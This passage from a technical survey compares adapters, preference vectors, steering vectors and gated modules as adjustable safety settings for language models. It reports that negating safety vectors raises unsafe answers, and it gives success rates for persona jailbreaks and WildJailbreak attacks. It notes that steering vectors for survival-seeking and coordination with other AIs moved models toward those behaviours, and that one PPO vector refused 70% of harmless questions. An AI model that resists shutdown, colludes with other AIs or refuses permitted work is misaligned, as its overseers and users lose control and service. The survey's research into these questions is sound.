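Mou and colleagues offer an explanation for why their adapters do little harm to the model's other abilities. A weight matrix responds more strongly to some patterns of activation than to others, and singular value decomposition ranks those patterns. The researchers compared the main patterns for the adapter with those for the original weights, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Even the highest similarities were typically below 0.1 for adapters, compared with generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

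Suppose a layer receives two numbers, and the original weights respond only to the first while the adapter responds only to the second. An activation of (3, 0) then gives the same output with or without the adapter, at every value of s. If safety were separate from other abilities in this way, a strength setting could change refusals without changing anything else.

The measured similarities are weaker support for this than they look. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, so values below 0.1 are not far from what unrelated directions would give. The comparison also covered only the eight strongest patterns on each side, out of thousands in the original matrix. The contrast with full fine-tuning is more informative, as is a test in which the adapter shifted activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless requests and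 more on jailbreaks.

The results of Xue and Mirzasoleiman also leave room for doubt about whether overlap with the original weights is the main cause of lost ability. Their adapters overlapped with those weights less than full fine-tuning did in most parts of the model, but sometimes only slightly less. They then tried to reduce the overlap further, with a penalty during training and by editing the finished adapters. If overlap were the main cause, this should have helped reliably, but the best variant did better on some tasks and slightly worse on another.

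In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) dispute that safety has a separate place in a model at all. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each, they subtracted the untuned weights from the tuned weights and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then trained the tuned models further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

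Changes along these directions were unusually effective in both mathematics and harmful training. They improved mathematics more than equally large changes in random directions did, and they also made the model more harmful. If the directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have depended on them far more than mathematics did. The researchers conclude that a model is sensitive to any kind of change along these directions.

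In another experiment, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting change. Harmfulness fell, but skill in mathematics also fell, and by more than when they removed random directions. They also measured how much different kinds of training overlap. Safety training and harmful training never had the greatest overlap of any pair, as one might expect if they used the same directions with opposite signs. In the models with dedicated safety tuning, safety training overlapped most with mathematics training.

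The two sides partly measure different things. Mou and colleagues asked whether an adapter trained to refuse avoids the patterns that the existing model relies on. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the directions of safety tuning serve only safety when the model later learns something else. An adapter can disturb the existing model little when it is added, even if its directions also matter for other learning.

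A developer who trains an adapter on refusals and measures its side effects at s = 1 has decent evidence that it carries only safety. A component extracted afterwards from an ordinary tuned model is much less likely to do so, because the subtraction also captures whatever else the tuning taught. Both kinds still need ability tests at other strengths, even if overlap is low at s = 1.

### Training in opposite directions

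A developer can also build a component from two models trained for opposite behaviours. If θ₊ is the weights of a model trained to favour harmless answers and θ₋ is the weights of a model trained to favour harmful ones, the component is θ₊ − θ₋.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's is useful because it cancels any change that both trainings make. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50. Training on short chat answers raises it by 0.03 in both models, and the preference raises it by another 0.02 in one and lowers it by 0.02 in the other. The models end at 0.55 and 0.51. The difference is 0.04, which is twice the effect of the preference and includes none of the shared 0.03.

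In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built such components for helpfulness and harmlessness in three models. They used the same human judgements to tune toward and away from each quality, swapping the labels on the better and worse answers to reverse the direction. They then added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors to the starting model, each with its own strength.

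The two trainings produced changes that were only partly opposite. The cosine between the changes, which would be −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions, ranged from −0.47 to −0.71. Learning to be harmful therefore involves more than unlearning harmlessness, and a preference vector includes something of both changes.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the harmlessness score was −2.27 with no vectors, 1.97 with vectors from the positive models alone, and 3.59 with the full difference. Some of the gain from 1.97 to 3.59 may come from the full vector being longer, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of a better direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the cosine for harmlessness was −0.68, the full vector would be about 1.8 times as long as either of its parts if the parts were equally long.

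It also makes s = 1 a convention, because no training run produced the model at that setting. An ordinary adapter at full strength does give the model that training produced. Liang and colleagues chose 1 because their validation scores peaked near it.

They varied the strengths of the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors from −1 to 1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each quality rose and fell smoothly with its setting, and negative values reduced it, as expected. A finer sweep from 0.5 to 1.5 showed mild trade-offs between the two, while the model kept its commonsense knowledge within a moderate range of strengths. Two reward models scored the sweep, and they were trained on the same preference data as the vectors, which probably favours the vectors. When people ranked the answers of four methods, the preference vectors came first for helpfulness but third for harmlessness.

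The researchers also made vectors with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that optimises a model against a reward model. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors scored higher than the DPO versions on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the model refused 70% of 817 harmless questions, compared with 10% with the DPO vectors. Choosing by reward scores alone would therefore have favoured the version that refused far more harmless questions. The PPO vectors also varied a great deal between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a setting tuned on one might not suit another.

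Adding more vectors caused interference. The table gives scores for Llama-3.2-3B, with every vector at strength 1. Each column has its own scale, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
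| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

The counselling vector, which teaches a supportive manner, lowered honesty below that of the starting model. An operator who offered it as a harmless option would be lowering honesty without changing the honesty setting. Even the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had a cosine of 0.34 to 0.40, so changing one setting also moves the model some way along the other.

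Contrastive weight steering applies the same subtraction to narrower traits, such as flattery. A developer has a model answer simple questions under instructions to show the trait or its opposite, removes the instructions, trains one adapter on each set of answers, and subtracts one adapter from the other. On unfamiliar questions, this changed the substance of flattering answers more than steering vectors did, which often changed only the tone. It also helped a model trained on ordinary school mathematics problems keep refusing harmful requests worded as such problems. The checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests, which give little evidence of whether the method damages open-ended answers.

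When the trait is safety, contrastive training has the drawback that the developer must deliberately create a harmful model, and the component then includes what that model learned. At a negative strength, the software adds this to the starting model. An ordinary safety adapter is made without harmful training, although reversing it may be dangerous too. Liang and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases preference vectors check their safety and provide usage guidelines.

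### When more safety tuning is less safe

A model can be less safe at s = 1 than at s = 0, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. In a small informal project, *LLM Safety Alignment*, LickyArc fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on medical exam questions. None of the questions was harmful, yet unsafe answers to 550 test prompts rose from 4.73% to 21.27%.

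To repair the damage, the project trained a deliberately unsafe copy of the original model and subtracted its weights from the original's. This gave a safety vector, which LickyArc added to the damaged model at several strengths. A strength of s = 0 leaves the damaged model unchanged, and s = 1 adds the whole vector.

| Strength s | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| −1 | 64.73% |
| 0 | 21.27% |
| 0.25 | 19.09% |
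| 0.5 | 18.55% |
| 1 | 36.36% |

Reversing the vector at −1 made the model far worse, which confirms that the vector points the right way. But adding it at full strength also made the model worse than adding none. LickyArc attributes this to overshooting: the vector was about as large as the entire change from the medical training, and adding all of it may have disrupted what the model's refusals depend on.

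The threshold units described earlier show how that can happen. Suppose the refusal signal is the output of the first unit, with its input of 1, minus three times the output of another unit. That other unit outputs nothing until its own total, −0.6 + 0.5s, becomes positive. At s = 1 the first unit outputs 0.3 and the other outputs 0, so the signal is 0.3. At s = 2 they output 0.8 and 0.4, so the signal is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The component still increases the first unit's output, but it now also activates the other unit, which lowers the signal by more.

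The numbers deserve limited trust because the project used one training run for each version and one model as judge, and it chose the best strength on the same prompts used to report the result. The improvement from 0 to 0.5 is 15 prompts out of 550 and could easily be noise. The deterioration from 0 to 1 is 83 prompts, too many to attribute to the choice of prompts, though another training run might give a different curve. The vector was also repairing a damaged model, whereas a shipped setting would normally act on the model the developer trained it for.

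Even so, one counterexample shows that a higher setting is not always safer. The usual test of usefulness would not have detected the problem, because the score for medical answers rose slightly, from 0.457 at s = 0 to 0.466 at s = 1.

### What speaks for and against an adapter

The strongest practical argument for an adapter is that changing s takes little computation. As long as the software keeps the adapter separate from the main weights, it can compute W₀x + s·B(Ax) for an activation x. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, the second term adds less than 1% to the multiplications. The value of s can also differ between requests, so a clinic at 0.8 and a school at 1 could share one copy of the model, and a gate could choose the value automatically. A full task vector is much less convenient because it is as large as the model, and every new strength requires recomputing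 all the weights or storing another merged copy.

An adapter trained directly on refusals has the best safety results of the forms described here. Preference vectors give users a separate setting for each behaviour, but each behaviour requires two training runs, and the side effects grow as more vectors are added. A vector recovered by subtraction takes almost no computation to make, but its maker knows less about what it contains than with the other forms.

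The main weakness is calibration. Nobody can determine the safe range by inspecting the weights, and a range that holds for one model may fail after that model is fine-tuned for another purpose, which operators do routinely. If an operator trains a model on medical questions and then attaches the developer's safety adapter, the developer's measurements no longer apply. A developer who ships an adapter should state exactly which model version it belongs to, and an operator who changes that version has to measure the whole range again before offering the setting.

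## Packaging the tuning as a steering vector

A steering vector is far smaller than an adapter. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of 3,584 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 7 and 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. A developer can make a steering vector in minutes without training anything. But most vectors push the model the wrong way on some inputs, and a few do so on average.

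### Computing a vector from examples

Suppose a developer wants a vector for flattery, and suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. The developer runs the model on two questions, first with a flattering answer to each and then with a frank one, and records the four activations.

| | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (5, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
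| Question 2 | (3, 3) | (0, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Average | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |

The difference between the averages is the vector v = (3, 1). When a new request produces the activation (2, 2), the software adds s·v to it, and the later layers turn the result into words. In a simplified model, the answer opens with either "Great" or "Actually", and the score for "Great" minus the score for "Actually" equals the first number in the result minus the second.

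| Strength s | Activation | Lead of "Great" | Probability of "Great" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 12% |
| 0 | (2, 2) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | (5, 3) | 2 | 88% |

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of examples share. If the flattering answers were all about cooking and the frank ones all about tax law, the vector would also point from tax law towards cooking. Using the same questions for both groups prevents this.

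The developer chooses the order of subtraction. Subtracting flattering from frank gives (−3, −1), a vector for frankness. The two files differ only in their minus signs, and neither records which trait its vector strengthens, so without documentation an operator can easily apply a vector backwards.

Developers usually compute a vector from a model that already has safety tuning. That tuning stays in place at s = 0, but a negative strength can counteract it.

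### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues made this averaging a standard method. Their examples were multiple-choice questions, so the two texts in each pair differed only in the final answer letter. They tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The table gives the average probability, over 50 questions, that the 13-billion-weight version assigned to the answer showing each behaviour.

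| Behaviour | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring quick rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven behaviours moved in the intended direction at both positive and negative s, though rarely by equal amounts. Success on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free answers. When GPT-4 rated the smaller 7B model's free answers for refusal, the average was 4.60 at s = −1 and 4.62 at both 0 and 1.

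The researchers measured how steering affected performance on general-knowledge questions with two options each. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the seven vectors, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.65 at s = 1 and from 0.57 to 0.64 at s = −1. Panickssery and colleagues consider this no significant loss. But guessing would score 0.50, so subtracting the vector for making things up, which a developer might well want to do, removed almost half of the model's lead over guessing when it lowered the score to 0.57. Adding the refusal vector lowered the score to 0.59.

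### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic automated the production of examples and called the resulting vectors persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from only a plain-language description of a trait. It also explains that negative strengths can be used to suppress a trait that later fine-tuning introduced by accident.

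Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, applied the method to six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: malice, flattery, making things up, humour, passion and helplessness. For each trait, they averaged 200 answers, which came from asking 20 questions under five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair encouraged the trait and the other discouraged it. They raised and lowered each trait, and another model rated each answer for the trait and for coherence.

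Strong steering made the answers incoherent whether the vector amplified or suppressed a trait, but coherence fell sooner and more steeply with amplification. Izawa and colleagues attribute this to the distance from the model's normal writing, since suppressing a trait leaves a fairly neutral answer, while amplifying it strongly produces an extreme persona that the model rarely writes in.

MMLU, the usual ability test, did not detect the problem. Scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent, probably because a multiple-choice question requires only a letter, while an essay requires hundreds of good tokens in a row. Izawa and colleagues reduced the damage by steering only a few attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, instead of the whole residual stream.

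### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents a chat model's default character as a whole. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant.

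Jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful answers significantly less common, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models.

Steering in the opposite direction made models more likely to adopt a role fully. For example, when asked to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Jailbreaks also succeeded slightly more often, until text quality broke down.

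The axis includes associations from pretraining as well as what alignment tuning added. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, the models more often described themselves as helpful people such as therapists and consultants.

Adding a fixed vector has a general weakness, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out: the push ignores how much of the behaviour is already present. Lu and colleagues avoided this with "activation capping", which acts only when the model strays. If v has length 1 and h·v measures how far the activation h lies along the axis, the software computes

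h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where τ is a chosen minimum. With τ = 5, an activation at 3 moves up to 5, while one at 7 stays where it is. Adding 2·v to both would have moved the second to 9 for no benefit.

In the two models that Lu and colleagues report on, capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the result is probably slightly overstated. Capping also replaces s with a threshold, which a developer could offer as the setting instead.

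The signs of steering vectors are easy to confuse. The positive end of Lu and colleagues' assistant axis is the safer one, but the positive end of a persona vector for malice is the malicious one. An operator who set both to 1, hoping for a safer model, would strengthen the assistant persona but also add malice. Anyone who publishes a vector should describe its positive end and include sample answers at both signs.

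### When flipping the sign does not reverse the behaviour

Even with the right documentation, −v may not do the opposite of v. A behaviour may be strongest near the model's normal activation, so steering in either direction weakens it. In Panickssery and colleagues' results, flattery fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at s = 1 and to 0.56 at s = −1, though the drop at s = 1 is so small that it could be noise. In free answers from the 7B model, the rating for coordination with other AIs rose in both directions, from 0.26 to 0.94 at s = 1 and to 0.58 at s = −1.

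Some behaviours have no single opposite. For example, steering away from the assistant character produced invented humans in one model and software-like characters in another, because "not the assistant" covers many different characters.

A vector can also contain a component that does harm whether the vector is added or subtracted. Azizi and colleagues measured how much small changes along different directions affect a model's next word. Along a few "sharp" directions, tiny changes had large effects that varied from input to input. These directions typically made up only 1–5% of a vector's squared length but accounted for much of its effect on longer answers.

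On three of the four behaviours tested, the averaging method produced vectors that had the opposite of the intended effect at most layers in some models. For example, a vector meant to increase refusal lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 78% to 36–44%, depending on where it was applied, and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 62% to 24–52%. Removing the sharp component raised the rates to 88–98% and 74–76%, respectively.

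Negating the faulty vector also helped, but less. In the four cases where the refusal vector worked backwards, the negated vector left refusal rates 23 to 38 percentage points below those of the corrected vector, because the erratic component remained, with its sign flipped. The researchers counted refusals mainly by keywords, which can be unreliable. For a third model, Mistral-7B, this method gave an unsteered refusal rate of 12%, while a judging model gave 52%, so the comparison between vectors is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

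*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes another way for the sign to be wrong. A vector can detect a trait very well and still suppress it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B separated texts with and without the trait almost perfectly (0.97, where 0.5 is chance), yet adding it made the model less wealth-seeking. Torop et al. selected the 45 clearest examples across three models and five traits, so the results show that such vectors exist across these models and traits, but not how common they are.

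They also proposed a check that requires no written answers. The software adds the vector to one attention head and checks whether this strengthens or weakens the trait's representation in later heads. The check identified backwards vectors with 82% accuracy, and changing the signs it flagged improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Because it is wrong 18% of the time, a developer still needs to test the model's behaviour at both signs before release.

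### Inputs on which steering works backwards

A steering vector that pushes the model the right way on average can still push it the wrong way on individual requests. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested contrastive activation addition on two chat models with 40 sets of questions. On several sets, steering pushed the model the wrong way for almost half of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets. Steering pushed the model the wrong way for about a third of all inputs, and the share varied from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

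Both studies measured the gap between the scores of two possible answers. A small push the wrong way may leave the chosen answer unchanged, so these figures overstate the share of users who would notice. For a safety setting, however, such a push matters most for requests the model was already close to answering.

Part of the problem is that vectors pick up irrelevant features, such as the letter labelling an answer. In their examples, Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B was the answer showing the behaviour, but some vectors still worked much better when it was A and others when it was B.

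The examples may also give different directions. In the worked example, both questions gave the difference (3, 1). Differences of (8, −1) and (−2, 3) have the same average, but the second points partly against that average. The vector would be identical, so its file would not show that the examples differed. Braun and colleagues found that steering was stronger and more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way. A developer can check whether they do before steering the model.

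In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2026) concludes that the method is too simple for some behaviours. A vector pushes every activation along one straight line, but the model may represent the behaviour in a more complicated way, and more examples would not fix that mismatch.

How well a steering vector works also depends on the surrounding prompt. Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well in one setting usually worked in others, but less well on average, and for some behaviours they failed after reasonable changes to the instructions. This matters to operators, who nearly always write their own instructions for the model.

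Later work has not removed the problem. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. Very high strengths did shift the answer scores, but often made the text incoherent or off topic. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* found that Qwen3.6-27B similarly lost coherence when steered with a fixed vector for honesty or compassion at higher strengths.

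Other forms of steering have had similar trouble. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried three of them on up to 36 models, many of which showed no improvement. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) stresses how much success varies with the behaviour. The literature survey in *SteerCheck* (2026) adds that changing only the source of the activations can change the result. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reliability figure measured for one behaviour or model will hold for another.

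### Using vectors to strengthen safety

The best results for safety come from a method that builds the steering into the model's weights. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) call it Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) in *Turning the Spell Around*. Without training, it makes a small permanent change to the weights that pushes the model towards its existing refusal behaviour. The table shows four of the nine ordinary chat models they tested, before and after the change.

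| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Successful WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3% → 99.5% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 89.4% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 99.3% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 91.8% → 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% → 100% | 100% → 99.0% | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% → 99.1% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 14.8% → 1.8% |

Direct harmful requests almost never succeeded after tuning, while disguised ones still often did. The smallest model had the worst side effects, refusing many more harmless requests. For most models, the average score on six ability tests changed by less than half a point. Mou and colleagues' safety adapter also reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, but from a much lower starting rate, so the two studies' tests differ too much to rank the methods.

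ROSI also restored refusals in the Dolphin models, whose makers had trained them to ignore safety. One Dolphin model went from refusing 65.8% of harmful requests to refusing all of them, but 82.8% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against it.

Abu Shairah and colleagues first had to instruct these models to refuse, so that there was refusal behaviour to measure. When they skipped this step, three of the four models refused less than before; one fell from 64.4% to 47.8%. A vector calculated from examples that lack the behaviour can point in an unhelpful direction.

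As published, ROSI merges its change into the model's weights, so it has no strength setting after release. But the change has rank 1, like the smallest adapter, so a developer could store it separately and scale it the same way.

*Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* (ICLR 2026) is closer to a setting for individual users. Its vectors work while the model runs, without training, to suppress content that a particular person doesn't want to see. The paper compares three ways of estimating the direction and favours one based on matched pairs. It reports less unwanted content across several open models, with little effect on helpfulness. Users of such a system can ask for more caution than the default, which is easier to justify than letting them ask for less.

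### One direction for refusal, or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on a single direction in their activations. This helps explain why a change as small as ROSI can have a large effect, and why a rank-1 adapter was enough to teach refusal in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

Later results suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. Azizi and colleagues compared the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues with one computed by contrastive activation addition and found cosines of only 0.01 to 0.20, so the two were nearly unrelated. Some of the difference may come from noise, since the contrastive activation addition vector often had the opposite of its intended effect. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Zheng and colleagues, who found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately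 from whether they will refuse it.

A developer therefore can't protect refusals by checking one direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the cosine between another trait's vector and the refusal vector did not predict the measured effect on refusal, so even a vector for a harmless trait may weaken safety by accident when that cosine is low.

The same study shows why similarity is a poor guide more generally. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, even though each vector can have a different effect on the other's behaviour. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with clear effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

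### Compared with an adapter

| | Steering vector | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,096 numbers for each steered layer in an 8B model | 131,072 numbers for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16 |
| Making it | Run examples and average; no training | Train on examples |
| Running cost | One addition per token at each steered layer | Under 1% more multiplications in that matrix |
| Precision | The same push for every input | A push that depends on the input |
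| Undoing it | Stop adding it | Unload it, unless it is merged |
| Misuse | A weight holder can make a new one cheaply | Reversal requires the adapter file |

Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Both methods require little computing for a developer. The difference in the computing needed to run the resulting models is also too small to determine which method to choose.

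Precision matters more, and a steering vector is less precise than an adapter. An adapter's effect depends on the activation it receives, so training can teach it to change the activation a lot when a request is harmful and very little when someone wants a recipe. A vector adds s·v in both cases. If v is strong enough to make the model refuse the harmful request, it may also make it less likely to answer the harmless one. Capping reduces this problem by leaving some activations unchanged, but the developer then has to choose a threshold as well as a direction.

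A steering vector is safer to remove than a safety adapter. If the vector fails or someone turns it off, the model keeps whatever tuning is in its weights, while losing the adapter removes the safety tuning.

Keeping a vector secret offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone can use them to record activations and calculate another vector. Panickssery and colleagues warn that people could use their method to make a model more harmful. Keeping an adapter secret offers slightly more protection, since replacing it takes a small amount of training.

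A steering vector takes little compute and is easy to remove. These advantages may outweigh its unreliability when it adjusts tone, persona or extra caution on top of a model's existing tuning, provided the developer tests it on each behaviour at both positive and negative strengths. A vector alone is a poor choice for refusals, because making the model more likely to comply with even a small share of harmful requests could defeat the purpose of refusing.

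## Building the setting into the model, or tying it to the request

A developer can add an adapter or steering vector to a finished model. Other designs build the setting into the model's structure, or let software choose the strength based on the request or the user's permissions. These designs range from a setting that users change freely to adapters that a provider loads only for approved professionals.

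### A dial inside the model

Decoding-time Realignment blends untuned and tuned predictions but keeps two models in memory. Zhu and colleagues wanted to blend them without the second model. They copied the model's first layer and put the copy in front of the original. A layer adds a change to its input, and they set the matrices that produce this change to zero, so the copy initially passed its input on unaltered. They then applied preference tuning only to the copy.

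When the model runs, the text takes two routes, one through the added layer and one around it. Both routes continue through all the original layers. The software then blends the two resulting sets of scores, with weights of 1 − s and s.

The position of the new layer matters. In Llama3.1-8B, tuning only the bottom layer gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 24.8%, compared with 8.2% for the top layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the added layer did almost as well as tuning every weight (45.1% against 45.5%). Training the added layer took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for tuning every weight, according to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, the successor to this work.

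The design saves the memory of a second set of weights, but each token still goes through the original layers twice. The successor paper reports that the model's stored record of earlier tokens doubles in size and that the system generates text more slowly. Blending the two routes in an early layer would avoid most of this, but it often made the model repeat itself, for example in strings of exclamation marks.

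Zhu and colleagues intend the dial for users. On Qwen2.5-7B, turning it up improved open-ended answers but worsened mathematics, as the first section showed. Raising s from 0 to 2 also increased the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 56.4 to 61.1. Results on MT-Bench, where a model answers a question and then a follow-up, showed another drawback.

| Strength s | First answer | Answer to the follow-up |
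|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 8.17 | 7.53 |
| 1 | 8.21 | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 8.48 | 5.94 |
| 2 | 8.51 | 5.58 |

A user who chose a setting by looking at first answers would pick 2 and then get poor replies for the rest of the conversation. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to their preference data, which contained only single exchanges. That can't be the whole explanation, because tuning all the weights on the same data gave a follow-up score of 7.80. The other three models they tested showed no comparable drop. Training the starting model more on long conversations reduced the problem. Lowering the strength from s = 2 for the first answer to 0.3 for the second also helped, giving a follow-up score of 7.71.

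The best strength can therefore change within a single conversation, which is a lot to ask a user to manage by hand.

### When a negative setting helps

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* applies the same added layer to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers trained the layer on short explanations with the long working removed. At s = 0 the model reasons at length, as it did originally, and at s = 1 it answers quickly. Most of the change in length happens around s = 0.5. Above 1, the answers become even shorter but less accurate.

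At settings below 0, the 7-billion-weight model reasoned for longer than it originally had and scored higher on all three mathematics tests, by nearly 4% on average. Two of the tests came from AIME, a difficult competition for American school students.

Negation was useful here because the component encoded brevity, so reversing it led to more reasoning. Negating a component that encodes refusals would favour compliance. Banning negative values for every component would lose some benefits, so the lower limit should depend on what each component was trained to do. An operator may also want to limit longer reasoning because it costs more to run.

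A developer can also find a good strength and build it into an ordinary model, which runs at normal speed but doesn't let users change the strength. The researchers did this with a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model by training it to imitate a blend of its untuned and tuned versions. Training at s = 1.5 made its reasoning 37% shorter than the untuned model's, and it matched or beat the tuned model on all three tests. At s = 5 the reasoning was 48% shorter, but the score on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 41.3% to 31.3%.

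### A gate that switches the tuning on

Krishna and colleagues at Apple let a classifier choose the strength. Their alignment component reads the untuned model's activations and produces its own scores for the next token. The software blends these scores with the untuned model's, again with weights of s and 1 − s.

The classifier reads the same activations and labels the user's request safe or unsafe. The software sets s to 0 if the request is safe, so the untuned model answers alone, and to a strength the developer has fixed in advance if it is unsafe. Neither the classifier nor the component changes the untuned model's activations, so one pass through that model is enough for all three. If the component changed the activations, as a steering vector does, the classifier would need a separate pass to read the original ones.

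The two main kinds of component the researchers tried with Zephyr-7B were a small side network and a tuned copy of the model's last two layers. The table compares them with an ordinary adapter that is always on. The second column shows how much each version reduced the model's score for assisting with harmful requests.

| Version | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra computation |
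|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter, always on | 93% | 90% | None |
| Side network, always on, best setting | 45% | 91% | Under 1% |
| Side network, gated | 93% | 98% | Under 2% |
| Copied layers, always on | 86% | 92% | About 6% |
| Copied layers, gated | 83% | No clear loss | Under 8% |

The gated side network has the best figures, but some of the 93% may reflect badly written answers rather than refusals. Krishna and colleagues trained the network in an even blend with the untuned model, at s = 0.5. In the gated version they set s to 1 for unsafe requests, so the network wrote those answers without the untuned model's scores. When they raised the strength that far without a gate, conversation quality fell quickly. StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers as well as to refusals, a problem the researchers acknowledge for an earlier version of the network. Poor writing would matter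 little in answers to requests for help with a crime, but people whose harmless requests the classifier mislabelled would get it too.

The copied layers are easier to interpret because they produce good text on their own. Adding the gate removed the measurable loss in conversation performance but lowered safety by three points, probably because the classifier missed some harmful requests.

How well the gate works depends on the classifier, as Krishna and colleagues point out. When they attached the same kind of classifier to Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked a random unsafe request above a random safe one 93% of the time. A separate guard model with 7 billion weights did so 90% of the time and doubled the computation. But when the untuned model has no safety training, even a few misses make the system much less safe. If the untuned model's StrongREJECT score counts as 100, a 93% reduction leaves 7. If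 attackers found wording that got one in ten harmful requests past the classifier, the average would rise to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 100 = 16.3, more than double.

### A gate with intermediate values

A switch treats a borderline request as either wholly safe or wholly unsafe. *CLEAR* (2026) replaces the switch with a risk score between 0 and 1 and uses that score as the strength of a safety adapter:

W = W₀ + s(x)·BA

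where x is the user's request. A request with a score of 0.1 gets a tenth of the adapter, and one with a score of 0.9 gets nearly all of it. The model first reads the request with the adapter off, and a small network computes the score from its activations. The score then stays fixed for the whole answer, so the gate can't respond if an answer takes a dangerous turn. The scoring network has 664,129 weights, while Llama Guard 3, a widely used separate guard model, has 8 billion.

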